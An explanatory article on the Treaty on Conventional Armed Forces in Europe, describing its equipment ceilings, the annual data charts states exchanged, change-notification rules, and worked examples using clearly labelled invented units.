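# The annual information exchange and change notifications of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

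## What was the CFE Treaty, and why did its members declare their forces?

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) was an arms control agreement between the members of NATO and those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance of the Cold War. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. "Conventional" here means non-nuclear. The treaty capped the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each side could keep in Europe, and required both sides to get rid of any excess. Each year, every member also had to tell all the others in writing which of its units held such equipment and where those units were.

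Earlier talks on cutting troops in central Europe opened in Vienna in 1973 and closed in February 1989 without an agreement, according to an overview of the treaty by NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation. New negotiations began in the same city five weeks later. They covered weapons across the whole continent, and their stated aim was to remove the means of launching a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive.

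### The five categories and the ceilings

The full text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the official British print. Article IV sets the same ceilings for the Western and Eastern groups of members, each of which the treaty calls a "group of States Parties". Article VI limits each country to about a third of all the equipment that the treaty allowed in Europe. In practice this limit constrained only the Soviet Union, which declared 20,694 tanks in 1990, while Germany, the next largest holder, declared 7,133.

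The table shows the ceilings alongside the holdings that the two groups declared in November 1990. The Federation of American Scientists lists these holdings by country in its history of the treaty.

| Category | Ceiling for each group | Of these, in active units | Ceiling for any one state | Eastern group declared | Western group declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
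| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

Because the ceilings were the same for both groups, the Eastern group had to cut more tanks. It was more than 13,000 over its limit, while the Western group was about 5,000 over. Both groups were below their helicopter limits, and the Western group was also below its aircraft limit.

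Equipment in these five categories became known as treaty-limited equipment and is defined mostly by physical characteristics. A battle tank is a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn full circle. Artillery has a calibre of at least 100 millimetres and includes mortars and rocket launchers. Armoured combat vehicles include troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles with a cannon of at least 20 millimetres, and a small class of lighter vehicles with tank-sized guns. A combat aircraft is a fixed-wing aircraft with weapons for attacking targets, or a reconnaissance or electronic-warfare version of one. An attack helicopter must carry guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming them.

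Tanks counted equally toward the ceiling regardless of age or quality, so a T-34 of Second World War design used up as much of it as a modern T-80. Some vehicles share a chassis with a troop carrier but have no cannon and no room for an infantry squad. The treaty calls these look-alikes, and states had to report them although no ceiling applied. Other equipment was exempt from the ceilings because of its use or status, such as vehicles still in the factory, museum pieces, prototypes used only for research, equipment awaiting export, and the troop carriers of internal security forces. Members still had to report several of these groups, because a state could use any exemption to hide equipment.

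The ceilings applied only inside the "area of application", the members' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, including islands. Tanks in Siberia or Texas therefore did not count. On the Soviet side, the area ended at the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. In Turkey, it excluded the south-east.

The treaty also limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery by region, because a total for the whole continent would still have let one side mass its armour at the border. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes four concentric zones centred on Germany, with a special zone for the northern and southern flanks. In the innermost zone, made up of Germany, the Benelux countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, each group could keep 7,500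 tanks in active units. On the flanks, which ran from Norway and the Leningrad district in the north to Turkey and the Caucasus in the south, the limit was 4,700. Each group had to keep ground equipment above the active-unit limits in fenced storage sites with no more than three gates.

### Why the ceilings needed declarations

How much equipment each state had to eliminate depended on how much it already held as well as on the ceiling, and Article VIII took the state's own declaration as the starting point. At signature, every member declared its current holdings and the maximum it would hold in future. The members of each group agreed on these maximums so that together they stayed under the ceiling. The difference between a state's holdings and its maximum was the least it had to eliminate, which the treaty calls its "reduction liability".

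The Soviet Union, for example, declared 20,694 tanks. A statement by its government in June 1991 gives its overall limit as 13,150, so it had to cut at least 7,544. If a state's holdings differed between signature and entry into force, the larger figure counted, so it could not reduce its obligation by moving tanks out of Europe after signing. Each state had 40 months from entry into force to finish its reductions, with a quarter due within 16 months and 60 per cent within 28.

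The declarations also gave inspectors places to visit. Under Article XIV, inspections check compliance "on the basis of the information provided", and they are counted by "object of verification". This is usually a regiment, a brigade, an air wing or a separate battalion that holds equipment limited by the treaty, though a storage depot, a repair unit, a training school or a military airfield can qualify. A "declared site" is the physical place, including its boundary and training grounds, that contains one or more of these objects. A barracks that housed a tank regiment and an artillery regiment would be one declared site with two objects of verification, and inspecting both would count as two inspections.

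The number of objects also mattered because it determined how many inspections a state had to accept. The quota was 20 per cent of its declared objects in the first 120 days, and different shares later. Governments had an incentive to under-report both their units, to receive fewer inspectors, and their tanks, to have fewer to destroy. The negotiators plainly did not expect anyone to take the figures on trust. Under Article XIII, each state is responsible for its own information, and receiving a declaration does not imply accepting it.

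A declaration gave the other members precise claims to check. Governments already had intelligence estimates of each other's armies, but once a state had listed its units, numbers and locations in writing, a satellite photograph of an unlisted tank park was evidence that its declaration was inaccurate. Article XV allows members to use satellites and other national means of observation, forbids them to interfere with one another's, and bans concealment that would impede the checks, except for ordinary camouflage during training and operations.

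The first exchange took place on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing. Delegates stacked their data books on long tables in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna and went from table to table collecting everyone else's. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the American negotiator Lynn Hansen, who recalled the "aura of a bazaar" and officers eager to compare the declarations with their own estimates. Within days delegates were questioning the Soviet figures.

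Questions of this kind went to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, on which every member had a seat. The group held two regular, confidential sessions a year to settle compliance disputes, differences of interpretation and technical points. It decided by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection, so a state under suspicion could block a finding against itself. That state could not prevent the question from being raised, though, because every member had the right to put any issue on the agenda.

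Governments also agreed to a looser yearly exchange of information on their forces under the Vienna Document, an agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). NATO's *Conventional arms control* describes that document as politically binding and intended to promote trust and transparency. The yearly sets of listings under the CFE Treaty, known as CFE returns, were a legal obligation, and governments used them to enforce numerical limits.

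### Thirty members and two starting dates

The treaty could enter into force only after every signatory had ratified it, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, before that happened. Eight of its successor states had territory in the area of application: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine. In May 1992 they agreed at Tashkent to divide the Soviet equipment allowance among themselves. In June, at a conference in Oslo, they and the other signatories confirmed that the treaty now had 29 parties. The number rose to 30 when Czechoslovakia split into two states at the start of 1993.

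Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stayed out of the treaty. In October 1991 the members acknowledged that its area of application did not include the three countries, and the Soviet government agreed to keep counting its equipment there as its own. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, but the treaty kept the Eastern group as a list of countries because its ceilings were set for two groups.

The treaty applied provisionally from 17 July 1992 and entered into force in law on 9 November 1992, so accounts differ on when it took effect. *Europe arms treaty comes into force* (Bellamy, 1992), published in *The Independent* that July, announced a start that week. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the record of the government that keeps the original, gives the November date. As a British minister told Parliament that December (Hansard, 1992), several states had still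 not ratified by the summer, and many of the others did not want to wait for them. All 29 therefore agreed in Helsinki on 10 July to apply the treaty provisionally. Belarus and Kazakhstan completed the ratifications on 30 October, ten days before the treaty entered into force.

Under the Helsinki agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, every deadline that the treaty had tied to entry into force ran from the provisional date in July 1992 instead of from November. The 40 months for reductions therefore ended in November 1995 instead of March 1996. Annual returns were due every 15 December, but the treaty waived the first one if entry into force fell within 60 days of that date. Because the deadlines ran from July, the members owed their first annual return in December 1992, a year earlier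 than if they had run from November.

The duty to declare forces began before either date. A separate protocol put the article on information exchange into provisional effect from the day of signature, along with the Joint Consultative Group, so the members had one another's figures and a forum for disputing them before any of them had to destroy weapons.

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. The NATO members then suspended the treaty too, which left the information exchange without a basis.

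### How much equipment the members destroyed

Estimates of how much equipment was destroyed under the treaty differ by a factor of two. Graef credits the treaty with contributing to the destruction of more than 70,000 pieces of treaty-limited equipment, and notes that estimates range from 50,000 to more than 70,000 depending on the period they cover. NATO puts the total at over 100,000, with almost 6,000 on-site inspections to verify it.

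The declarations of November 1990 give a rough way to judge these numbers. In the categories where a group exceeded its ceiling, the excess totalled just under 45,000 items, about 34,700 in the East and 10,200 in the West. The required cuts were somewhat larger, because each state had to come down to its own maximum even if a neighbour in the same group was below its own. An estimate of 50,000 is therefore close to what the treaty strictly required. NATO's figure is about half of the 201,000 items that the two groups initially declared, and almost certainly includes equipment that governments scrapped after the deadline or beyond their obligations. NATO publishes no breakdown, so the lower range is the safer measure of what the ceilings required.

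## What did each state hand over every December?

Each state's CFE return was a set of printed tables in the same fixed layout, so an officer who could read one state's return could read any other's. The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* sets out what each state had to report, and the *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information* contains the blank forms, Charts I to VI. Chart I covers the chain of command, Chart II the national totals, Chart III the holdings and location of each unit, Chart IV equipment outside the armed forces, Chart V the sites open to inspection, and Chart VI the places where inspectors could enter the country.

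Each return opened with a cover page giving the state's name, the language, the date of the exchange and the date the figures applied to. States could write in English, French, German, Italian, Russian or Spanish. They numbered every line of every table, so a delegate with a question could point to the exact entry.

### When the returns were due

States owed a full return on four kinds of occasion.

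| Occasion | Deadline | Date to which the figures applied |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of the treaty | 19 November 1990 | 19 November 1990 |
| Entry into force | 30 days afterwards | Date of entry into force |
| Every year | 15 December | 1 January of the next year |
| End of the 40-month reduction period | After the period ended | End of the period |

The return for entry into force was due in mid-August 1992, counting from the treaty's provisional start that July. The reduction period ended in November 1995, so members had to prepare two complete returns for dates about six weeks apart, one for the end of the reductions and one for 1 January 1996.

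States had 90 days to correct the figures they gave at signature for units, sites and equipment outside the armed forces, and the corrected figures then counted as the ones given at signature. In *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (1991), SIPRI researchers Koulik and Kokoski treat the exchange of 18 February 1991 as the final one when they count objects of verification. The protocol has no correction period for the December returns.

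The break-up of the Soviet Union made one more exchange necessary, because inspections were about to begin and the new states needed lists of their own. At the Oslo conference in June 1992, according to the text printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the members agreed to send one another by 1 July lists of their objects of verification and declared sites as of 19 November 1990, along with their points of entry.

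Officers compiled the December return before 15 December, but its figures had to be correct for 1 January. If a battalion was due to hand ten tanks to another unit on 20 December, the return had to list them under the new unit. Part of every return was therefore a forecast, and if a state's plans slipped over the holidays, its figures could be wrong on the first day they applied. The advantage was that all thirty returns described the same day, so a tank that one member sold to another in late December should have appeared only once, in the buyer's return.

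### The chain of command and the record numbers

In Chart I, each state listed the structure of its forces in the area of application, with separate listings for land forces and for air and air defence forces. Each listing ran from the highest headquarters down to brigades and regiments, or to wings in the air force. It also included independent battalions and squadrons, which answer directly to a headquarters above brigade level.

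The names and numbers in this example and in the later tables are made up. Suppose a Western member in central Europe has a 4th Armoured Brigade with 88 tanks. The brigade belongs to the 2nd Division of I Corps. Most of it is based in a barracks at Aldern, but one of its infantry battalions has its own barracks at Morsten, 31 kilometres to the north. The brigade's part of Chart I would look like this.

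| Line | Record number | Unit and type | Next higher command | Command above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0200 | 2nd Division (armoured) | I Corps | Army Command |
| 18 | 0207 | 2nd Supply Regiment (supply) | 2nd Division | I Corps |
| 19 | 0214 | 4th Armoured Brigade (tank) | 2nd Division | I Corps |

The supply regiment has no tanks or other reportable equipment, but it still has a line because states had to list combat, support and supply units. Other governments could see from this chart how a whole army was organized, including the parts not subject to any ceiling. The battalion at Morsten is missing because it reports to the brigade, and Chart I listed nothing below that level.

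Each state gave every unit its own permanent record number and used it in the other charts and in every later return. The 4th Armoured Brigade would still be 0214 if the government renamed it or moved it to a different division, so a reader could follow it from year to year. Unit names are a poor guide because armies often reuse an old name for a new formation. Declared sites also had permanent numbers.

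### National totals

Chart II is a short table of the state's holdings in each category, broken down by type, such as Leopard 2 or T-72. It has one form for tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery and another for aircraft and attack helicopters. On the first form, the state also had to split its totals by area, because the treaty limited ground equipment by region. The aircraft and helicopter form has no area column because the limits on them applied only to Europe as a whole.

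The regional limits overlapped. Koulik and Kokoski describe a central zone inside a larger one that added the western Soviet districts and countries such as France, Italy and the United Kingdom. A third zone contained both and added Spain, Portugal and the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts. A tank in an active unit in Hungary counted toward the limits of 7,500 for the central zone, 10,300 for the second, 11,800 for the third and 16,500 for the whole area. A tank in Greece, on the flank, counted toward only the flank limit of 4,700 and the overall limit of 16,500. The Kiev district also had its own limit of 2,250 tanks. Other members needed the area column to check anything other than the continental total.

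Two more columns also follow from the limits. One shows how much equipment was in the fenced storage sites, where the limits on active units did not apply. The other divides armoured combat vehicles into troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles, which are light vehicles with tank-sized guns. Each group could keep up to 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, of which no more than 18,000 could be of the last two kinds and no more than 1,500 could be heavy armament combat vehicles.

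Chart II would include the invented brigade's 88 tanks only as part of a total. If the state had 700 Leopard 2 tanks in the central zone, the chart would list 700 on one line, without showing which units held them.

### Holdings by unit and place

Chart III contains most of the detail, breaking the totals down by unit and location. For every unit with reportable equipment, the state gave the record number, name, peacetime location and number of items in each category. The chart has separate versions for land and air forces. States had to give numbers by type at division level and below, but only the total in each category for a corps or an army.

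The location consisted of a place name and coordinates to the nearest 10 seconds of arc. Ten seconds of latitude are about 310 metres, so rounding could shift a coordinate by up to about 155 metres north or south, and by less east or west. This is precise enough to find a barracks on a satellite photograph, but not a particular garage. The location given was the unit's normal station, so a brigade that spent January on exercise elsewhere still appeared at its home barracks.

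For the invented brigade, Chart III would have two lines:

| Record number | Unit | Peacetime location | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Look-alikes | Artillery | Bridge-layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0214 | 4th Armoured Brigade | Aldern, 52°14′20″ N, 10°31′40″ E | 88 Leopard 2 | 90 Marder, 40 M113 | 22 M113 command posts | 18 M109, 12 mortars | 4 Biber |
| 0215 | 42nd Mechanised Battalion | Morsten, 52°31′00″ N, 10°31′40″ E | 0 | 45 Marder, 10 M113 | 6 M113 command posts | 6 mortars | 0 |

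The Marder is an infantry fighting vehicle and the M113 a troop carrier, so the state would list them separately within the same column. The battalion at Morsten has its own line and record number because it is stationed apart from the brigade. In this example, the brigade's line includes the battalion's equipment, following the annex's rule that a division's total is the sum of everything below it. Adding the two lines would count 55 armoured combat vehicles twice.

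Chart III covers places that held equipment as well as units. States had to list storage sites, repair units, training schools, military airfields and the sites where they were destroying surplus weapons. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's copy of the treaty, the inspection rules set minimum sizes for two of these. A training school counted if a unit there used at least 30 limited items, or more than 12 in any one category. An airfield counted if at least six limited combat aircraft or helicopters regularly flew from it.

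Each state put tanks that belonged to neither its army nor its air force, such as those of its marines, at the end of the listing in the same detail. In June 1991 the Soviet government separately undertook to report its coastal defence troops and naval infantry in the same detail and on the same dates as other units of this kind.

Each state reported its forces abroad in its own return. The United States, for example, listed an American brigade in Germany, with Germany as the host in the location column. The brigade's tanks counted as American holdings under the treaty's limits, wherever in Europe they were.

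### Why states reported equipment that no ceiling covered

In Chart III, states had to report the five limited categories as well as look-alikes, bridge-laying vehicles, transport helicopters, armed helicopters without guided weapons, and training aircraft. Of these additional types, only bridge-laying vehicles had a limit, which was 740 in active units for each group.

Look-alikes show the reason most clearly. The brigade at Aldern and Morsten has 40 M113 troop carriers and 22 M113 command posts, which have desks and radios in place of a squad's benches. From the fence or by satellite, an observer would count 62 nearly identical vehicles. If the return listed only the 40 troop carriers, the state would seem to be hiding 22 more. Listing the command posts in a separate column accounts for the difference.

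Without this column, a state that wanted extra troop carriers could have relabelled some as command posts and left them out of its return. Because it had to declare the number, type and unit of its look-alikes, an inspector could ask to see them.

In some cases the physical difference between a troop carrier and its look-alike was small. The MT-LB, a light armoured vehicle that the Soviet army used in large numbers, counted as a troop carrier. Under the treaty's list of vehicle types, a state could turn one into a look-alike by removing the squad seating on the left-hand side and welding the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points, which would not change how it looked from outside. In its 1991 statement the Soviet government promised to modify 753 of its declared MT-LBs in this way, to make up for the same number of armoured combat vehicles in its naval infantry.

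States therefore exchanged photographs as well as numbers. At signature, each state gave the others photographs of its equipment types from the side, the front and above. For look-alikes, it also had to include an interior view showing the feature that set the vehicle apart. The photographs were black and white, 13 by 18 centimetres, with a measuring rod in the frame for scale. The type names in the charts referred to these photographs, so a reader who found "M113 command post" in a return could look it up.

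Helicopters posed the same problem. The treaty lists the Mi-8, the BO-105 and the OH-58 Kiowa both as multi-purpose attack helicopters, which it limited, and as combat support helicopters, which it did not. A particular helicopter counted as an attack version if it had guided weapons and an aiming system for them. If states had reported only the attack versions, nobody could have told whether an unlisted Mi-8 was a transport or an attack version left out by mistake.

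The return had no column for armoured ambulances. Because ambulances have special status under the Geneva Convention, armoured ones counted neither as troop carriers nor as look-alikes, even though an M113 ambulance looks much like any other M113.

### Equipment outside the armed forces

States used Chart IV to list equipment in the five treaty-limited categories that was in the area of application but not in service with the regular armed forces. Most of it was exempt from the ceilings. The level of detail required depended on who held the equipment and why.

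| Equipment | What the state had to report |
|---|---|
| Tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and specialised attack helicopters of internal security forces | Number and type at each site, with coordinates |
| Troop carriers, heavy armament combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters of internal security forces | One total per category for each administrative region |
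| Decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal | Number and type at each site, with coordinates |
| Surplus vehicles awaiting conversion to civilian use | Number and type at each site, with coordinates |
| Equipment awaiting export | Numbers, and the location of the larger sites |
| Equipment used only for research and development | One national total per category |
| Equipment in transit for up to seven days | Nothing |
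| Equipment still in manufacture, and museum pieces | Nothing |

Internal security forces are troops, such as interior ministry units and border guards, whose peacetime job is inside the country. The treaty was stricter about their infantry fighting vehicles than about their troop carriers. A state could give these forces up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles, no more than 600 of them on the flanks, and any above 1,000 counted toward its ordinary ceilings. Checking these limits required numbers for each site. Troop carriers had no such threshold, so a figure for each region was enough.

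A reader of the return could learn that a region had 300 police troop carriers, but not where any of them were. Under the inspection rules, a unit outside the regular armed forces was not an object of verification, so these vehicles did not add to the number of inspections that the state had to accept. At Oslo in 1992 the members tightened the rules slightly by promising not to raise the number of infantry fighting vehicles in their security forces above the 1990 level, with some room for states that had very few.

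For export stock, a state had to give a site's location only if the site normally held more than 15 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces combined, more than five combat aircraft, or more than ten attack helicopters. Smaller holdings appeared only in the national total. The treaty left the Joint Consultative Group to agree on the format for these numbers.

A state did not report tanks it was shipping through Europe between two places outside the treaty area unless they stayed for more than seven days. This kept ordinary shipments out of the returns and prevented states from keeping unreported equipment in Europe indefinitely by claiming it was in transit.

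States reported new tanks in their annual returns only after the tanks had left the factory. Koulik and Kokoski point out that the treaty also provided no permanent monitoring of production plants, so the other members had no reports or inspectors to show them what was on the assembly line. The treaty exempts such vehicles only while they are being manufactured, "including manufacturing-related testing", and only if this matches the state's normal practice.

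The treaty also capped some of the exemptions. A state could keep decommissioned equipment at no more than eight sites, and the total could not exceed 1 per cent of its declared holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. If a state reported an unusually high number of any exempt equipment in more than two annual returns in a row, the others could ask for an explanation in the Joint Consultative Group. The text does not define "unusually high", so this rule worked more as a way to raise questions than as a limit.

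### Declared sites and points of entry

Chart V rearranged much of the information in Chart III by place, for inspectors. Each state listed its declared sites in alphabetical order, giving each site's permanent record number, its coordinates, the points of entry that served it and the objects of verification on it. For every site and every object on it, the state gave the number of items in each category.

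Suppose that the battalion at Morsten routinely keeps five of its Marders in the brigade's repair hall at Aldern, and that six old tanks are also waiting there for scrapping. The entries would then be as follows, without the breakdown by type:

| Site and record number | Point of entry | Holder | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Look-alikes | Artillery | Bridge-layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
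| Aldern, S003 | 2 | All equipment in service at the site | 88 | 80 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| | | Object 4: 4th Armoured Brigade (0214) | 88 | 75 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| | | 42nd Mechanised Battalion (0215), from Morsten | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | No unit, "decommissioned" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morsten, S037 | 2 | Object 41: 42nd Mechanised Battalion (0215) | 0 | 50 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The two sites together have 130 armoured combat vehicles in service, the same number as the brigade's line in Chart III. An inspector who expected to find the battalion's 55 at Morsten would count 50, and the other five would be listed under Aldern. The six old tanks would also appear in Chart IV, with the coordinates of the barracks. States marked other exempt equipment at their declared sites in the same way, with the words "security", "export", "reduced" or "research".

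Each state gave its objects of verification running numbers, and the last number in the list had to equal the state's total. Other governments could use that number to work out how many inspections the state had to accept. If the invented state's list ended with object 60, it would have to accept 12 inspections in the first 120 days, at the opening rate of 20 per cent. The running numbers could change every year as units came and went, which is one reason the list also gave permanent record numbers.

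A state could treat a battalion as part of the main location if the battalion was within 15 kilometres of its brigade headquarters or of the brigade's other battalions. If Morsten had been 12 kilometres from Aldern, the state could have declared 59 objects instead of 60. An army with many small barracks close together could use the rule to remove a good number of objects from its list and so face fewer inspections.

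Chart VI, the shortest form, lists the points of entry, where inspectors had to arrive and leave. It gives each point's coordinates and whether inspectors could come by air, sea or land. The "point of entry" column of Chart V uses the numbers from this list.

In the December return, states also had to list former declared sites that their armed forces still used but from which they had withdrawn all reportable equipment. This list has no chart, and each site stayed on it for three years. Without it, these sites would have disappeared from the return, even though a state could quickly move equipment back into an empty barracks with a working garage. States also reported yearly totals for equipment that had entered or left service or the treaty area.

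### What the charts have no columns for

For the tens of thousands of items in normal service, the negotiators settled for charts that give the number, type and place, without identifying individual machines. A state that had listed 88 Leopard 2 tanks and swapped ten of them for others of the same type had nothing to correct. Elsewhere, the treaty required a state to keep a register of the factory number of each surplus weapon it destroyed, and to give the serial numbers of the helicopters and training aircraft it disarmed to take them out of the count.

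The 1990 forms also have no column for soldiers, and the treaty set no limit on them. But by 2008, American diplomats included personnel in the data that members owed under the annual exchange. The forms have no columns for ammunition, fuel, spare parts or the number of tanks that could drive, so no one could tell from a return whether a brigade was ready to move.

### Delivery on paper and by computer

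The treaty required states to send their information in writing, through diplomatic or other official channels. The annex required the tables to be in "mechanically or electronically printed form", so they could not be handwritten. The Joint Consultative Group could change the forms without a formal amendment, because the protocol classed such changes as minor technical matters.

By 2008 members were also exchanging the data as computer files. *CFE/JCG September 16* (2008), a cable to Washington from the US Mission to the OSCE, describes how experts came from their capitals to a data workshop in Vienna a few days before the exchange and put their submissions into the common format. That year the organisers asked to hold the exchange on Friday 12 December so that the experts would not have to stay over the weekend. The American delegate objected that the treaty fixed the date as 15 December,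 and no other delegation supported the earlier day, though Germany said it could be flexible. The organisers extended the workshop to 15 December instead.

*CFE/CSBM* (2008), the mission's next report on the subject, gives the outcome as of the end of December. Of the 30 members, 27 had delivered their returns on paper. Russia, which had suspended its participation a year earlier, sent nothing. Belarus had sent its data only electronically. The mission was still waiting for a "nil report" from Iceland, which has no army but still had to confirm that it had nothing to declare. The electronic exchange also covered 27 members, including Belarus but not Georgia, which had delivered only a paper copy, and that late.

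The Americans described the paper copy as the "required" information and the Belarusian file as no substitute for it. On 17 December, two days after the deadline, they asked a Belarusian representative about the missing documents. The representative blamed "technical problems" and hoped to deliver the printed return early the following week.

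## Which changes had to be reported between the December exchanges?

Each December return described a state's forces on 1 January, and Section VIII of the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required states to notify each other of certain later changes during the year. A state had to announce a permanent reorganisation at least 42 days before it took effect. When a unit's holdings in one of the five limited categories changed by 10 per cent or more, the state had to report the new figure within five days. Other members learned of smaller changes only from the next December return and the yearly totals that came with it.

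### Reorganisations

The 42-day rule covered every unit in Chart I, including supply and support units with no tanks. A state had to give 42 days' notice before it disbanded a brigade, created a new one or moved one to another division.

If the government of the invented state decides to move its 4th Armoured Brigade, with 88 tanks, from the 2nd Division to the 3rd on 1 September, it has to notify the other members by 21 July. The brigade keeps its tanks, barracks and record number, but the totals of both divisions change. Because 88 tanks is more than 10 per cent of the holdings of any division with fewer than 880, the government also has to report the new holdings of both divisions by 6 September.

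The protocol does not define "permanent". The United States took the word to cover any change in a unit's basic organisation, and gave the example of an armoured regiment whose authorised strength rises from 40 tanks to 45. Chart I contains no tank numbers, so another government could reasonably have argued that the chart had not changed. On the American reading, the state had to send one notification 42 days before the reorganisation and another within five days of the tanks' arrival. The second was required because five tanks is 12.5 per cent of 40.

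States did not have to report temporary moves under Section VIII. A brigade on exercise 500 kilometres from home kept its place in the chain of command, and its tanks still belonged to it. Peacekeeping raised the same question over longer periods. The members met in Vienna in May 1996 to review the treaty, and their *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996) lists, among the issues left to the Joint Consultative Group, how to treat equipment that had left its barracks for a United Nations or OSCE mission but still belonged to its old unit.

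### The 10 per cent rule

States applied the 10 per cent rule separately to each unit and each category of equipment. The rule covered units with their own line in Chart III, down to brigades, regiments and battalions stationed apart from their parent. The state compared the unit's current holding with the figure in the last annual exchange. Its message had to give the actual holding after the change, so the other members could replace the old number in their files.

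The smallest reportable change was a tenth of the declared figure, rounded up to a whole number. For a brigade with 58 tanks, a tenth is 5.8, so the state had to report a gain or loss of 6 tanks within five days but could leave a change of 5 until December. The table applies this rule to that brigade and to the two invented units at Aldern and Morsten.

| Holding in the last annual exchange | Ten per cent | Smallest change to report | Largest change without notice |
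|---|---|---|---|
| 42nd Mechanised Battalion, 6 mortars | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 42nd Mechanised Battalion, 55 armoured combat vehicles | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Brigade with 58 tanks | 5.8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4th Armoured Brigade, 88 tanks | 8.8 | 9 | 8 |
| 4th Armoured Brigade, 130 armoured combat vehicles | 13 | 13 | 12 |

Because the threshold was a percentage, it was strictest for the smallest holdings. The government would have to report the loss of a single mortar at Morsten, but it could send eight extra tanks to Aldern without reporting them.

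The battalion at Morsten has its own threshold only because it is more than 15 kilometres from the rest of its brigade. The American government's commentary on the treaty, the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, applies the 15-kilometre rule to the listing of units as well as to the counting of objects of verification. If Morsten were closer, the state could include the battalion's vehicles in the brigade's total of 130 without listing them separately, and could then add 12 armoured combat vehicles to the battalion without notice, instead of 5. The rule could therefore mean fewer notifications for an army as well as fewer inspections.

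The rule did not cover changes of type within a category. If the state replaced all 40 of the 4th Armoured Brigade's M113 troop carriers with Marder infantry fighting vehicles, the brigade would still have 130 armoured combat vehicles, and the state would not have to report the change. Yet the Marders, unlike the M113s, counted toward the separate limit of 18,000. A state could also replace a brigade's old tanks with modern ones between Decembers without notice. The rule did not apply to look-alikes or bridge-layers.

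The rule seems not to have covered depots either. It refers to the protocol's paragraphs on units, but storage sites, repair units, training schools and airfields come under a different paragraph. On this wording, a state could fill or empty a repair depot between exchanges without sending a notification. Article X of the treaty had separate rules for fenced storage sites. A state had to give notice before it removed equipment for temporary use. Without notice it could remove only ten items, or 10 per cent if that was fewer, and only for maintenance or modification.

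Small deliveries during the year added up, because states measured every change from the last annual exchange. If the brigade with 58 tanks received five in February and one more in May, the state had to report a holding of 64 within five days of the May delivery. The text is less clear about changes that were later reversed. If the brigade gave the six tanks back in June, it would again have 58, as in the annual exchange, so on a literal reading the state would have no change to report. The other members would then have 64 in their files for the rest of the year.

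In 1996 the members were still working out what the rule meant. The *Final Document* includes agreed understandings on notifications of 10 per cent changes, but it also lists a "common understanding" of the same obligation among the issues that needed further work. The list does not describe the disagreement.

### How much a state could change without notice

A state with forty brigades of 58 tanks each could add five tanks to every brigade without sending a notification before December. Its total would rise from 2,320 to 2,520, and the 200 extra tanks would be enough for three more brigades of the original size.

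It might seem that the divisions above these brigades would cross their own thresholds, since each of them received several small additions. They would not. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the holdings of a division's units in the last exchange, and d₁, d₂ and so on the changes since then. If every unit is below the threshold, each change is smaller than a tenth of that unit's holding. Then

|d₁ + d₂ + …| ≤ |d₁| + |d₂| + … < (h₁ + h₂ + …) / 10

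The right-hand side is a tenth of the division's holding, so the division's gain is below its threshold too. A division with four of the brigades has 232 tanks and a threshold of 24, but gains only 20. The same argument applies to the corps and army above it.

The proof assumes that all the division's tanks belong to units with thresholds of their own. Some tanks did not, because states counted companies that answered directly to a division in the division's own figures. A division might have three brigades of 58 tanks each and a separate company of ten, 184 in all. If each brigade gains five tanks and the company doubles to 20, the division gains 25, which exceeds its threshold of 19. The state must then report the division's new total, although no brigade has crossed its own threshold.

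A state could add more tanks without notification by timing deliveries around the new year. If each of the forty brigades received five tanks in December, the return would list 63 tanks for each. Ten per cent of 63 is 6.3, so the new threshold would be seven, and each brigade could receive six more in January. Within a few weeks, a brigade could go from 58 tanks to 69, an increase of 19 per cent, without any change notification. Across all forty brigades, that would add 440 tanks, of which 200 would appear in that December's return and 240 in the next year's.

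These gains had limits. The ceilings applied all year, so a state already at its maximum would break the treaty by adding the tanks, whether or not it had to report them. It also had to give 42 days' notice before forming the extra tanks into new brigades. It could add them without a notification only by spreading them thinly over existing units, where they would have been less useful for an attack. In 1991 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly measured the military significance of a possible Soviet violation in combat-ready divisions rather than pieces of equipment. Two hundred tanks were 1 per cent of a group's overall allowance and 2.7 per cent of what it could keep in active units in the central zone.

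According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the protocol required data at a level of detail that other members could check reliably and at reasonable cost. A lower threshold would have added notifications of changes too small for satellites or occasional inspections to confirm.

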